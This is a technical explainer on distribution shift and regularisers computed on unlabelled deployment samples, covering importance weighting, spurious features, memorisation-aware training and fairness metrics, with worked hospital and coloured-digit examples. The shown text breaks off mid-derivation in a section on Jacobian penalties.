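# Distribution shift and regularisers that use a sample of deployment data

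## Training loss, distribution shift and what a deployment sample can add

Distribution shift is any difference between the training distribution, from which a machine-learning model's training examples come, and the deployment distribution, on which people later use the model. It is a common reason why models that did well in development do badly in use. In one family of remedies, developers add a term to the loss that training minimises and compute that term on a deployment sample. This sample consists of examples from the deployment distribution, or a close stand-in, that developers can collect in advance but usually cannot label.

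### What the training loss measures

In supervised learning a developer starts from n examples, each an input xᵢ with its correct label yᵢ, and searches a class of functions for one that predicts the labels. A loss ℓ scores each prediction; the simplest loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. What the developer wants is a model f with a low risk R(f, P), the average loss of f over an entire population P. Nobody can compute that average, because nobody holds the entire population, so standard training minimises the average over the sample:

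(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

This procedure is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM). As Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025) explain in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, it assumes that training and test examples come from the same distribution. When they do, the sample average approaches the risk as the sample grows, and a model that minimises the average nearly minimises the risk. If the developer sampled the wrong population, a larger sample does not correct the error.

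The training loss depends on the model only through its outputs at x₁, …, xₙ. Changing the output at any other input leaves the loss unchanged, so the loss carries no information about those inputs. The model's outputs there depend on the class of functions and on how the training algorithm searches it.

The usual safeguard is to hold back some examples and test on them. This can reveal that a model has memorised its training examples, but it does not help with shift, because the held-back examples also come from the training distribution. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) considers the set of all models whose risk on the training distribution is at most some small ε. Any two models in this set give nearly the same predictions on data from that distribution, so training and held-back data cannot be used to rank them. Their predictions may still differ on other data. In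 the paper's chest X-ray example, many images of patients with a collapsed lung also show the thin drain that doctors insert to treat it. A model can score well by detecting the drain and then fail on untreated patients, for whom it was intended. The drain is a spurious feature, meaning one that predicts the label in training but does so much less well in deployment.

### From one hospital to another

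Suppose developers at hospital A train a model to predict whether a patient has a certain disease (y) from the patient's scan and record (x). Hospital B then installs the model, but it may differ from hospital A in several ways.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes, but the distribution of labels for a given input, P(y | x), stays the same. For example, Hospital B's patients may be older, but a patient with a given scan and record has the same chance of disease at either hospital. In *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025) attribute this kind of shift to selection, meaning that the process that picked the training examples favoured some inputs over others.

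Label shift means that the disease is more common at B, but sick patients as a group look the same at both hospitals, as do healthy patients. P(y) changes and P(x | y) stays fixed, so the correct probability of disease for a given scan changes. If a finding occurs in 80% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones, a patient with the finding has a 47% chance of disease where 10% of patients are sick, and a 77% chance where 30% are. A model with hospital A's probabilities built into it will therefore underestimate the chance of disease at B.

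In subpopulation shift, both hospitals treat the same groups of patients in different proportions. Lee and colleagues write each population as a weighted mixture of the same component distributions, one for each group, and let only the weights differ. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) use the same notation in *WILDS*, a benchmark of ten datasets with shifts from real applications. *WILDS* also covers domain shift, where hospital B is a new component with weight zero in training because no training example came from its scanners or laboratory. The categories overlap, since a group that makes up one training patient in ten thousand is, for practical purposes, a new domain. *WILDS* includes hybrid cases, such as classifying satellite images from later years with good accuracy in every region.

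One of the ten datasets, Camelyon17, is close to the running example. The task is to classify whether a small patch of lymph-node tissue contains tumour. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) lists three sets: 302,436 training patches from 30 slides at three hospitals, 33,560 test patches from those same slides, and 85,054 test patches from ten slides at a different hospital. Each set has equal numbers of patches with and without tumour, so there is no label shift, but hospitals differ in how they stain tissue. One method Koh and colleagues tried minimises the loss on whichever training hospital has the highest loss. The resulting model was right on 93.7% of test patches from the training hospitals, but its out-of-distribution performance, the accuracy at the new hospital, was 68.4%. A developer with test patches only from the first three hospitals would not have seen this drop.

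### Adding a term to the objective

With a deployment sample u₁, …, uₘ to hand, the developer can minimise

(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + λ · Ω(f; u₁, …, uₘ)

in place of the training loss alone. The second term is a regulariser. It favours some models over others that fit the labels equally well, and the weight λ sets how much training loss the developer will give up for it. Since Ω depends on the model's outputs (or internal features) at the deployment inputs, the objective finally depends on what the model does there. One choice of Ω appears in *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift* (2020): the entropy of the model's predictions on the unlabelled images, which is high when the model is unsure and low when it is confident.

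Most regularisers that use a deployment sample fall into three kinds. Reweighting multiplies each training example's loss by an estimate of how much more frequent that example is in deployment than in training. Feature matching trains the model so that its internal features have the same distribution on the training data and the deployment sample. Consistency regularisation penalises a model for giving different outputs for inputs that should get the same output.

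Reweighting the training loss is equivalent to adding a term to it. Let r(x) be the frequency of x in deployment divided by its frequency in training, and let ℓᵢ be the loss on example i. The reweighted loss is (1/n) Σᵢ r(xᵢ) ℓᵢ, which equals the ordinary training loss plus (1/n) Σᵢ (r(xᵢ) − 1) ℓᵢ. We use the deployment sample to estimate r. If the shift is pure covariate shift and r is exact, the reweighted loss is an unbiased estimate of the deployment risk.

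In practice r is never exact. Enabe and Provasi (2026), in *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift*, split the error of a reweighted estimate into two parts. Wrong ratios cause a bias that more training data do not remove, and there is also a random fluctuation that grows when a few examples carry very large weights. For example, if a type of patient makes up 0.1% of training and 10% of deployment, its weight is 100, and one such patient in a training set of a thousand records accounts for a tenth of the total weight. Enabe and Provasi trained a network to estimate r under constraints, such as requiring the weights to average to 1, and derived a certificate, an upper limit on deployment risk that should hold with high probability. On real tabular data their method lowered the deployment error compared with ERM. However, one version of the certificate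 failed its test, and its reliability across the data splits varied with the size of the label shift, as one would expect from a method that assumes only covariate shift. Reweighting also cannot account for a type of patient that never occurs in training, because there is no loss to multiply by its weight.

### A limit on how much worse deployment can be

How far can the risk rise between training and deployment? For losses between 0 and 1 there is a simple answer. Write p(z) and q(z) for the probabilities that the training distribution P and the deployment distribution Q give to a labelled example z = (x, y), and ℓ(z) for the loss of the model on it. The total variation distance TV(P, Q) is half the sum of |q(z) − p(z)|. Because both distributions add up to 1, this equals the total excess of q over p at the points where q is larger. Then

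R(f, Q) − R(f, P) = Σ ℓ(z) (q(z) − p(z))

≤ Σ (q(z) − p(z)) over those z with q(z) > p(z) = TV(P, Q).

The second line drops the negative terms and replaces each remaining loss by its largest possible value, 1. For continuous data, integrals replace the sums. *Continuity of Generalized Entropy and Statistical Learning* (2020) gives the same argument for any loss with a bounded range, and the distance is then multiplied by the width of that range. *A Mathematical Theory of Learning* (2014) contains the bound as a lemma and adds that some loss function attains it, so no tighter bound in terms of TV alone can hold for every model.

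Here R(f, P) is the risk over the whole training distribution. A model that has memorised its sample may have a training loss of zero and a much larger R(f, P), and that gap is in addition to any caused by distribution shift.

Two problems limit the bound's usefulness. If a program can recognise without error which hospital a slide came from, the two distributions do not overlap, the distance is 1, and the bound allows any error rate. The sum also runs over labelled examples, while the deployment sample has no labels. Ben-David and colleagues dealt with the lack of labels in 2010, in a result that *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) restates. Their bound on the deployment error adds the training error, a distance between the two distributions of inputs, and the difference between the two labelling functions, which are the rules that assign correct labels at each place. Unlabelled data provide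 information about the distance between inputs but not about the labelling functions.

Even the distance between the two populations' inputs is hard to estimate from finite samples. A common substitute, also from Ben-David and colleagues, counts only differences that the chosen class of models can detect. The developer trains a classifier to predict which population an input came from. If its best accuracy, averaged over the two populations, is a, the estimate is 2a − 1, which is 0 when the classifier does no better than chance and 1 when it makes no errors.

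### The purple and green digits

Suppose we train a model to tell handwritten 2s from 4s, and we also have an unlabelled sample of deployment images. In training, every 2 is purple and every 4 is green, so the model can get zero training loss by classifying images by either shape or colour. In deployment, purple 2s, green 2s, purple 4s and green 4s each make up a quarter of the images, so colour doesn't predict the digit.

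The total variation distance between the training and deployment distributions is ½. Training gives probability ½ to purple 2s and ½ to green 4s, and deployment moves probability ¼ from each of these to the other two combinations. The colour rule is wrong on exactly these new combinations, so its risk rises from 0 to ½, the most that the bound allows. The shape rule's risk stays at 0, even though both rules have the same training loss and face the same shift.

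The deployment sample contains green 2s, on which the two rules give different answers, so the developer learns that the choice between them matters. But the images have no labels. The correct label could follow the shape or the colour, and the training set and unlabelled images would be the same in either case. A person knows which case is the real one, but the training algorithm has only the data. Any procedure that uses only these data must therefore return the same model in both cases. Whatever that model predicts for a green 2 or a purple 4 is wrong in one of the two cases. Its error averaged over both is 25%, and more unlabelled images will not lower it.

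Lee and colleagues make the same point with training images of cows on grass and camels on sand, where an unlabelled cow in the desert is ambiguous in the same way as the green 2. They train a network with several output heads that all fit the training labels, and add a regulariser that pushes the heads' predictions on the deployment sample towards statistical independence. One head may learn to classify by the animal and another by the background. To choose between them, the developer needs more information, such as the true label of an image on which the heads disagree, or which part of the picture each head uses. In experiments where the spurious feature predicted the training labels perfectly, their method with four labels from the deployment distribution beat two fine-tuning methods that used 128.

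A regulariser that picks one rule without any labels needs information from another source. For example, someone may know that recolouring a digit never changes which digit it is. They can then penalise models whose answer changes with the colour, which rules out the colour rule. That knowledge comes from the person who wrote the penalty, and the deployment images only provide inputs on which to apply it.

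Correlations in real data are rarely perfect, which helps a little. In one of the coloured-digit datasets in *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift*, colour agrees with the label in training with probability 0.95. The training examples where they disagree are labelled evidence against predicting the label from colour, unless the network memorises them.

### When the sample and the deployment mix differ

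Most regularisers of this kind also assume that the deployment sample is matched, meaning that it has the same mix of classes, groups and conditions as the data the model will be used on. If the model will be used throughout hospital B, records from the hospital's weekday clinic are not a matched sample, because they leave out people who arrive by ambulance at night.

Different terms fail in different ways. Lee and colleagues include an optional term that pulls the share of each predicted class in the deployment sample towards a target the developer chooses. They suggest using the training share if the developer expects the deployment share to be similar. Suppose a model is trained at hospital A, where 10% of patients are sick, and deployed at hospital B, where 30% are. With the training share as its target, the term pushes the model towards missing two thirds of the sick patients at B, although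 in Lee and colleagues' own experiments the results were not very sensitive to the target. A sample that doesn't match the deployment setting does similar damage if the developer takes the target from it, as when a sample from a clinic with 10% sick patients is used to set the target for hospital B.

A sample can match on the day of collection and stop matching later. Poudel (2026) analyses this case in *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift*, a preprint by an independent researcher. The world switches between two regimes, calm and crisis. Let π be the share of crisis in the training data and π′ its share in the future, and let R₀ and R₁ be the model's risks in calm and in crisis. The training risk is (1 − π)R₀ + πR₁, the future risk is (1 − π′)R₀ + π′R₁, and subtraction gives

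future risk − training risk = (π′ − π)(R₁ − R₀).

Suppose the hospital's crisis is an epidemic, and the model errs on 10% of patients in normal times and 30% in an epidemic. Suppose also that 5% of training patients came during an epidemic but 30% of future patients will. The model's overall error then rises from 11% to 16%, an increase of 0.25 × 0.20, even though neither normal times nor epidemics have themselves changed.

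Poudel tested the idea on 25 years of daily prices for ten stock indices. Each model trained on eight years of data and predicted the direction of the next day's move over the following two years, which gave 84 windows. For each window, Poudel computed a penalty by multiplying the change in the share of crisis days by an estimate of how distinguishable crisis days are from calm ones. When the crisis share was the one that actually occurred, the penalty had a rank correlation of 0.729 with the change in risk. When the crisis share was estimated from the training years alone, the correlation was 0.084, with a confidence interval that included zero. Yet a classifier separated calm from crisis days almost perfectly.

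The high correlation deserves some caution because Poudel calculates the change in risk from the terms of the identity itself. The change in crisis share is therefore a factor in both quantities, and they should rise together. The failure to forecast is more informative, although the estimator may be partly responsible, since it uses the daily chance of moving from calm to crisis as a proxy for the share of crisis days over two years. A better forecast may be possible, but it would still have to be based on the few crises in eight years of data.

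More training data can't replace a deployment sample when the mix changes. Ten times as many records from last winter describe that winter's mix more precisely, but don't bring it any closer to next winter's. The problem is worse if the training data contain no crisis at all. For that case, Poudel proves a lower bound on the worst-case error by constructing two kinds of crisis that leave identical traces in calm data but require different answers, much like the two worlds of the digits. No amount of calm data reduces the worst-case error below that bound.

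Sometimes the model itself causes the population to change. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) studies applicants who change their data to get a favourable decision, for example by overstating their income to get a loan. Developers can train on the data they expect applicants to submit in response to the model. If they assume applicants are perfectly rational, they may raise the threshold to block manipulation that many people never attempt, and the model then refuses honest applicants who qualified under the old threshold. A sample that predates the model cannot show how applicants respond to it.

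### Worst groups and fairness

Developers have little control over π′ − π but more over R₁ − R₀. If a model is equally accurate in every regime, or for every group, its overall accuracy stays the same when the proportions change. This is one reason to report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the subgroup where the model does worst. On a *WILDS* task that involves classifying land use from satellite images, Koh and colleagues report an accuracy of 55.3% for the Americas and 32.8% for Africa. The worst-group accuracy is 32.8%, and it doesn't depend on the share of African images in the test set.

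Two further measures compare groups directly, where a group usually means people who share a protected attribute such as race or sex. Demographic parity requires the model's decisions to be independent of group membership, so it must give positive predictions equally often in each group. Fairlearn's documentation page *Common fairness metrics* lists independence and statistical parity as other names for this measure. Equalised odds, which Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) introduced in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, requires independence only among people with the same true label. For a yes-or-no prediction, the groups must have equal true positive rates (the share of sick people the model flags) and equal false positive rates (the share of healthy people it flags).

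The same model can satisfy one measure and fail another. Suppose 30% of group A and 10% of group B are sick, and the model flags 80% of the sick and 10% of the healthy in both groups. Equalised odds holds exactly, but demographic parity fails because the model flags 31% of group A and 17% of group B. Accuracy is 87% in group A and 89% in group B, so the worst-group accuracy is 87%.

Hardt and colleagues object that demographic parity allows a lender to accept qualified people from one group and unqualified people from another, provided the acceptance rates match. This can happen unintentionally when there is little training data for one group. They also object that demographic parity rules out the perfect predictor whenever the true rates differ between groups, as they do in the example above. Equalised odds always permits the perfect predictor, but it also permits useless ones, such as a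 model that gives everybody the same answer.

In work with deployment samples, the measures differ in practice in what data they need. Demographic parity depends only on predictions and group membership, so developers can check it, or use it in a regulariser, with an unlabelled sample that records the group. Equalised odds and worst-group accuracy also require the true labels. A developer who has labels only from hospital A can measure both there, but needs an assumption about the shift to conclude anything about hospital B. For example, under label shift within each group, sick patients look the same at both hospitals and so do healthy ones, so the true and false positive rates stay the same, and equalised odds holds at hospital B if it held at hospital A. Under covariate shift, those rates may change, so equalised odds may no longer hold.

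## How a network can memorise exceptions and keep the wrong rule

In the coloured-digit data where colour agrees with the label in 95% of training images, the other 5% contradict the colour rule. These exceptions push the network away from the rule only while it misclassifies them. A large network can memorise each exception using details that no other image shares and keep classifying everything else by colour. Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, work out when this happens and propose a training method to prevent it.

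### Core features, spurious features and noise

Their model has two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, which they illustrate with cows and camels. Each input contains a core feature (the animal) centred on y, a spurious feature (the background, grass or sand) centred on a second variable a, and d random, example-specific noise features unrelated to y or a. In training, a equals y with high probability ρ. In deployment, it equals y half the time, so the background carries no information about the class. A factor γ scales up the spurious feature, so gradient descent learns it faster than the core feature. In their first simulation, ρ is 0.9 and γ is 5.

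Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the error that remains. Take a linear model with cross-entropy loss, which is −log pᵢ on example i, where pᵢ is the probability the model gives to the correct label. If the core feature equals the label exactly, the push on the core weight at each step is

(1/n) Σᵢ (1 − pᵢ).

Every example pushes the core weight in the right direction, in proportion to its remaining error. The background weight grows faster, and soon the examples with the usual background have pᵢ near 1 and contribute almost nothing, so nearly all of the push comes from the exceptions. Without noise features, the model can fit the exceptions only by relying less on the background and more on the animal, so the core weight keeps growing until the model fits them.

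Noise features give the model another way to fit the exceptions. When d is large, the noise vectors of two images are almost orthogonal, so the model can memorise a cow on sand by adjusting the weights on that image's noise, which raises pᵢ with hardly any effect on its other predictions. Once the model has memorised all the exceptions, the sum above is close to zero and the core weight almost stops growing, even if it is still small.

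Bayat and colleagues prove a version of this for linear models on large training sets. Without noise features, the trained model predicts the label of new examples correctly with probability approaching 1. With noise features, its prediction on a new example equals a, the background, with probability approaching 1. The second result requires d to be much larger than log n, and mγ² to be much larger than σ²d, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and m is the number of examples with the usual background. The condition on mγ² arises because all m examples push the same background weight, and their combined effect has to exceed what a single image can gain from its own noise. The proof makes the strong simplifying assumption that the core and spurious features are free of noise.

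### What 50 exceptions cost

Suppose a training set has 1,000 images of cows and camels, of which 950 show the animal on its usual background (grass for cows, sand for camels) and 50 do not. A rule that uses only the background is right on 95% of them. If the network also memorises the 50 exceptions, its training accuracy is 100%. The memorised details never recur in new images, so the network has only the background rule to use there. That rule is right about 50% of the time when background and animal are independent. It is always wrong on cows on sand and camels on grass, so the worst-group accuracy is 0%.

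A test on held-back images from the same source would show 95% accuracy, which many developers would accept. Suppose the animal is hard to make out, and the best rule based on it is right on 90% of images everywhere. The background rule would then score higher on the held-back test, although it would be 40 points less accurate in deployment. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off of this kind for linear regression, where relying on a spurious feature can lower the test loss as long as the test data come from the training distribution.

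In the same example, a network may also settle on the background for a reason that does not depend on how fast it learns each feature. To reach 100% training accuracy, a network that uses the animal must memorise the 100 images its rule gets wrong, while a network that uses the background must memorise only 50. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) argue in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* that training favours the solution with less to memorise. In their linear model, gradient descent tends towards the solution with the smallest weights among those that fit every point, and each memorised point adds to the size of the weights. The squared size therefore grows with the number of exceptions if the model uses the spurious feature, and with the size of the training set if it uses a noisy core feature. When exceptions are rare enough, the solution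 that uses the spurious feature has smaller weights.

### Memorisation-aware training

A model that memorises exceptions will get one right only if it was in the training set. Bayat and colleagues' four-step method, memorisation-aware training (MAT), uses this to find the exceptions.

1. Train two networks on random halves of the training set, and take each image's prediction from the network that did not see it. The procedure, called cross-risk minimisation (XRM), deliberately encourages both networks to rely on the spurious feature.
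2. Turn these held-out outputs into probabilities, with a temperature τ that sets how sharp they are.
3. Calibrate them by counting how often each true label occurs among images with a given held-out prediction. The result is p_ho(y | x), the probability of label y that the held-out prediction supports.
4. Train a new network f on the loss ℓ(softmax(f(xᵢ) + log p_ho(· | xᵢ)), yᵢ), and stop when worst-group accuracy on a validation set no longer improves.

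In the example, suppose the classes are equally common and the held-out predictions depend only on the background. After calibration, p_ho gives "cow" a probability of 0.95 for any image on grass and 0.05 for any image on sand. Before the new network has learned anything, its shifted output therefore gives the right label a probability of 0.95 on the 950 usual images and 0.05 on the 50 exceptions. The push towards using the background is 950 × 0.05 = 47.5 and the push against it is 50 × 0.95 = 47.5, so they cancel. Under ordinary training, both probabilities start at 0.5, so the push towards using the background is 475 and the push against it is 25. The push towards using the animal is positive in both cases, because every image supports it.

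The general reason is Bayes' rule. If the animal's appearance and the background are independent once the label is known, the log-probability of a label given both is a background term plus an animal term, up to a constant. The shift supplies the background term during training, so f only has to supply the animal term.

Bayat and colleagues tested MAT on four standard datasets. In Waterbirds, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the background is the spurious feature. In CelebA, the task is to tell whether a celebrity in a photograph has blond hair, and gender is the spurious feature. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and negation words are the spurious feature. In CivilComments, the task is to detect toxic comments. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent. The comparison method, Group DRO,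 requires the group of every training example and keeps raising the weight of whichever group has the highest loss.

| Dataset | ERM, groups known in validation | MAT, groups known in validation | ERM, no groups known | MAT, no groups known | Group DRO, all groups known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6 | 88.1 | 66.4 | 88.1 | 86.5 |
| CelebA | 47.2 | 90.5 | 54.3 | 89.9 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | 67.9 | 74.6 | 67.9 | 73.0 | 73.4 |
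| CivilComments | 69.5 | 74.0 | 67.2 | 68.1 | 73.8 |

MAT's gain is very large on CelebA and much smaller on the two text datasets. On CivilComments with no group information, it is only 0.9 points, and a combination of XRM and group DRO reached 72.2%. Two other methods scored slightly above 90% on Waterbirds, so MAT isn't the best on every dataset. MAT also lowers average accuracy, which fell from 97.3% to 90.4% on Waterbirds and from 95.6% to 92.4% on CelebA when the groups were known in validation.

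To check that memorisation had fallen, Bayat and colleagues estimated how much the probability of an image's correct label depends on having that image in the training set. On Waterbirds, a network trained by ERM had higher scores for birds on the unusual background than on the usual one. With MAT, the scores were lower overall and similar across groups. This fits the proposed mechanism, but the evidence comes from one dataset, and the scores are estimates because retraining without each image would take too much computation.

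MAT uses no deployment sample, so it is a useful comparison for methods that do. It shows how much a developer can gain from the labelled training data alone, but those data must contain exceptions. If every cow in them stood on grass, the held-out networks would make no revealing mistakes, and MAT could not tell the animal from the background.

### Importance weighting

A developer who has a sample of deployment data can use it to reweight the training data. This method, also called importance weighting, gives each training input x the weight q(x)/p(x), its density in deployment divided by its density in training. In the cow and camel example, images with the usual background make up 95% of the training data but 50% of the deployment data, so each gets a weight of about 0.53. The exceptions make up 5% of the training data and 50% of the deployment data, so each gets a weight of 10. Each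 group then has half the total weight, and the background rule has a weighted training error of 50%, the same as its error in deployment.

When a model is too small to fit every training example, the weights on the examples affect which ones it gets wrong. A network that memorises the exceptions has zero loss on every training example, so its weighted loss is zero whatever the weights are.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, looked for this effect in practice. They trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs on 5,000 images of each, with relative class weights from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected the share of test images the network classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, that share had no clear relation to the weights. Networks with different weights agreed on 82% of test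 images on average (after a majority vote over nine random seeds), while networks with the same weights but different seeds agreed on 78%. The result held when they flipped 5% of the training labels, and for BERT, a language model they trained to recognise paraphrases. However, the effect of the weights can take a long time to disappear. BERT needed over 100 passes before the share settled under the more extreme weights, and developers normally fine-tune it for three or four.

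Sagawa and colleagues varied the size of the network instead. They trained every network on a loss that gave each group equal total weight. On CelebA, the smallest network had a worst-group test error of 25.6% and still made errors on its training data. As the networks grew, training error fell to zero and average test error improved, but worst-group test error rose above 60%. On Waterbirds, the best small model had a worst-group error of 26.6%, compared with 42.4% for the best model that fitted every training point. In simulations, the harm from larger models disappeared when the researchers replaced the spurious feature with noise or made the groups equal in size.

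Discarding data worked where weighting had failed. Removing images at random until every group was as small as the smallest left 3.4% of the CelebA training set, and a large network trained on the remainder had a worst-group error of 15.1%. The number of images the network has to memorise may explain why. If the 950 usual images in the example are reduced to 50, the background rule still leaves 50 images to memorise, while the animal rule leaves about 10, so the animal rule now requires less memorisation. Weighting changes how much each image counts but doesn't remove any image that the network would have to memorise.

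### Why the weights stop mattering

For squared loss there is a short proof, which Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, give for linear models with more parameters than training examples. Let θ be the parameters and qᵢ the weight on example i. Each step of gradient descent is

θ ← θ − η Σᵢ qᵢ (θ·xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ,

where η is the step size. Every step adds some multiple of each training input to θ, so the total change is always a combination c₁x₁ + … + cₙxₙ. If the model ends up fitting all n labels, the n coefficients must satisfy n equations, and when the inputs are linearly independent these have exactly one solution. The weights do not appear in the equations. They affect the route that training takes, and the end point is the same.

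The proof still works when the weights on the training examples change during training, so it also covers group DRO. In a small check on six images of handwritten digits, five 0s and one 1, ERM, importance weighting and group DRO all reached the same parameters. Zhai and colleagues extend the result to very wide neural networks with squared loss, and show that a penalty on the size of the parameters changes little unless it is strong enough to noticeably worsen the fit to the training data.

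Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, which never reaches exactly zero, so the parameters keep growing while their direction settles. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, gave a formal account of the fading effect of importance weights in this setting. For a linear classifier on data it can separate, the direction approaches that of the max-margin boundary, which leaves the widest gap between the classes. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, give a simple explanation of why weights don't affect this direction. Giving a point a weight of 3 is the same as including it three times, and copies of a point don't move the widest gap.

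Let z be an example's margin, meaning how far the output lies on the correct side of the boundary. For large z the loss is close to e^(−z), so giving the example a weight w makes its loss about w · e^(−z) = e^(−(z − log w)). A weight of 10 therefore has the same effect as subtracting log 10 ≈ 2.3 from the margin. This matters when margins are around 3, but hardly at all when they have grown to 300.

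### Later work on the failure of weighting

Wang and colleagues conclude that the problem comes from the shape of the loss, not the size of the network. They replace the exponential tail with a polynomial one, so that the loss falls like 1/z^α, where z is the margin. Since w/z^α = 1/(z/w^(1/α))^α, a weight w now divides the margin by a constant factor instead of subtracting a constant amount, and its relative effect is the same at a margin of 300 as at 3. For linear models, they prove that the final direction depends on the weights. In one setting with unequal class sizes, they show that the max-margin classifier has a test error of at least 1/8, while the error of their weighted classifier goes to zero as the sample grows. In experiments with neural networks, their weighted loss beat weighted cross-entropy by up to 9% in test accuracy.

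Even a perfect estimate of the density ratio q(x)/p(x) from a deployment sample may be the wrong weight for a network that fits every training point. The proof for unequal classes uses weights close to the cube of this ratio. If one class is ten times as common as the other in training and the two are equally common in deployment, the rarer class needs a relative weight of about 1,000 rather than 10.

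Another option is to stop training before the effect of the weights has faded. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on four digit classes, two with 100 images and two with 10. With the ordinary loss, the network could tell the two common classes apart by step 40 but could not tell the two rare ones apart until step 183. With weights, it made balanced progress on all four classes by step 70. In their simplified model, weighting makes the network learn each distinction at the same speed but does not change the final solution. That is a good reason to stop early, but it doesn't tell a developer when. Zhai and colleagues add that early stopping helps on some easy tasks, but that in earlier comparisons on real applications these methods did not significantly beat ERM even with early stopping.

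The same analysis may apply to MAT, because its shift, log p_ho, is a fixed amount added to the outputs, much like the fixed handicap that a weight imposes. Wang and colleagues say that additive corrections of this kind eventually have no effect without regularisation or early stopping. Bayat and colleagues argue that shifts, unlike weights, change the final solution, and they support this with a simulation. But the shift in that simulation grows in proportion to the size of the parameters, while the shift in MAT's loss does not. MAT also stops early on worst-group accuracy, so its good results don't show that it would still work if trained to convergence.

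A regulariser computed on the deployment sample can remain large after the model has fitted every training label, so, unlike a weight on the training examples, it can keep changing the model.

### When memorising rare examples helps

Many datasets have a long tail of rare types, each with only one or two examples. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019), Vitaly Feldman argues that a model may have to memorise the labels of these examples to get close to the lowest possible error, because it has no other evidence about their types.

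Suppose there are 200 rare breeds, and each makes up 0.1% of all animals. In a training set of 1,000 images, about 74 of these breeds will appear exactly once. Together they make up about 7.4% of future images. If no general rule predicts their class, a model that does not learn from single examples can only guess. With two classes, those guesses will be wrong on about 3.7% of all future images. A model that fits the single examples can avoid those errors if it recognises other animals of the same breed. If the breeds became twice as common in deployment, the benefit would double.

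Feldman's definition of memorisation is broader than fitting an image through its noise. Under his definition, a model memorises an example if it predicts the label when the example is in the training set and probably would not otherwise. This includes examples whose labels the model then applies to similar examples. The cows on sand also meet his definition, but the network fitted each image using pixels that no other image has, which did not help it classify new images of cows on sand. It would have done better to learn what cows on sand have in common with all other cows.

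Memorising a rare type of example helps when the type recurs, its training label is correct, the model fits it through features that later members share, and no broader rule would have covered it. Memorising hurts when it replaces a rule the model could have learned, and the rule the model kept then fails under a shift. It is uncertain how widely the benefit applies. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, warns that the settings assumed in theory may not match typical datasets, and that memorising can harm a model when many labels are wrong.

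Memorisation can also be harmless. Bayat and colleagues fitted a curve to data with noisy targets and varied the strength of the example-specific features. When these features were weak, the model learned the true curve and used them only to fit the noise, so its predictions on new points stayed accurate. When they were ten times stronger, the model used them to fit much of the data and only partly learned the curve. Both models had almost no training error.

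Training data alone may not reveal whether an exception is a mislabelled example or a useful example of a rare type. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorisation, points out that the two are statistically indistinguishable at training time. MAT has the same difficulty. If someone has labelled a cow on grass as a camel by mistake, the held-out networks' predictions will differ from the label, and the image will get the same shift as a real camel on grass.

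## When a penalty covers the ways inputs change at deployment

One kind of regulariser penalises a network for responding to changes in its inputs, and the developer has to choose which changes the penalty covers. *The Matching Principle* (Rajput, 2026), a single-author preprint, studies that choice in a linear model simple enough to solve by hand. It also reports experiments on neural networks, which its main theorems do not cover.

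### The two matrices and the Jacobian penalty

Suppose hospital B's scanner produces brighter images than hospital A's. The same slide gives an input x at A and an input x⁺ at B, and the correct label is the same for both. Write Δ = x⁺ − x for the change. Rajput summarises all such changes in the matrix

Σ_task = E[ΔΔᵀ],

where E is the average over deployment changes. For any direction u of length 1, uᵀΣ_task u is the average squared size of the change along u, and it is 0 if inputs never change in that direction. The theory leaves out shifts that change which features predict the label, which come up later in the hospital studies.

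The encoder is the part of a network that turns an input into internal features. Its Jacobian J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of those features with respect to the input, so a small change δ moves the features by about J(x)δ. The developer chooses a penalty matrix Σ′, and training minimises

task loss + λ E[Tr(J(x)ᵀJ(x) Σ′)].

The trace, Tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The trace in the penalty equals the average of |J(x)δ|² over random changes δ with E[δδᵀ] = Σ′, so the penalty measures how far the features would move under the changes the developer has chosen. Drift is the average squared distance the features move under the real deployment changes. For small changes, drift is approximately the same trace with Σ_task in place of Σ′, so a penalty with Σ′ = Σ_task, which Rajput calls matched, targets drift directly.

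One penalty of this kind is much older. Take a linear prediction w·x with squared error, and add random noise δ to the input, with mean zero and variance σ² in every direction. The average error is

E(y − w·(x + δ))² = (y − w·x)² + σ²|w|²,

because the cross term averages to zero. Training on noisy inputs is thus the same as adding a quadratic penalty on the weights. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise Is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, extended this to neural networks, where the noise acts as a penalty on the network's first derivatives. For small noise this is the Jacobian penalty with Σ′ proportional to the identity matrix, which spreads the penalty evenly over all directions. Rajput credits Bishop for this, and also credits a 1991 method, TangentProp, for penalising sensitivity along chosen directions. The new question is what happens when Σ′ and Σ_task differ.

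### What happens to a direction left out

In the linear version, the encoder computes w·x. Let v be the weights that the task alone would produce. Rajput replaces the task loss with the squared distance from v, so training minimises

½|w − v|² + λ wᵀΣ′w.

Setting the gradient to zero gives w − v + 2λΣ′w = 0, and therefore

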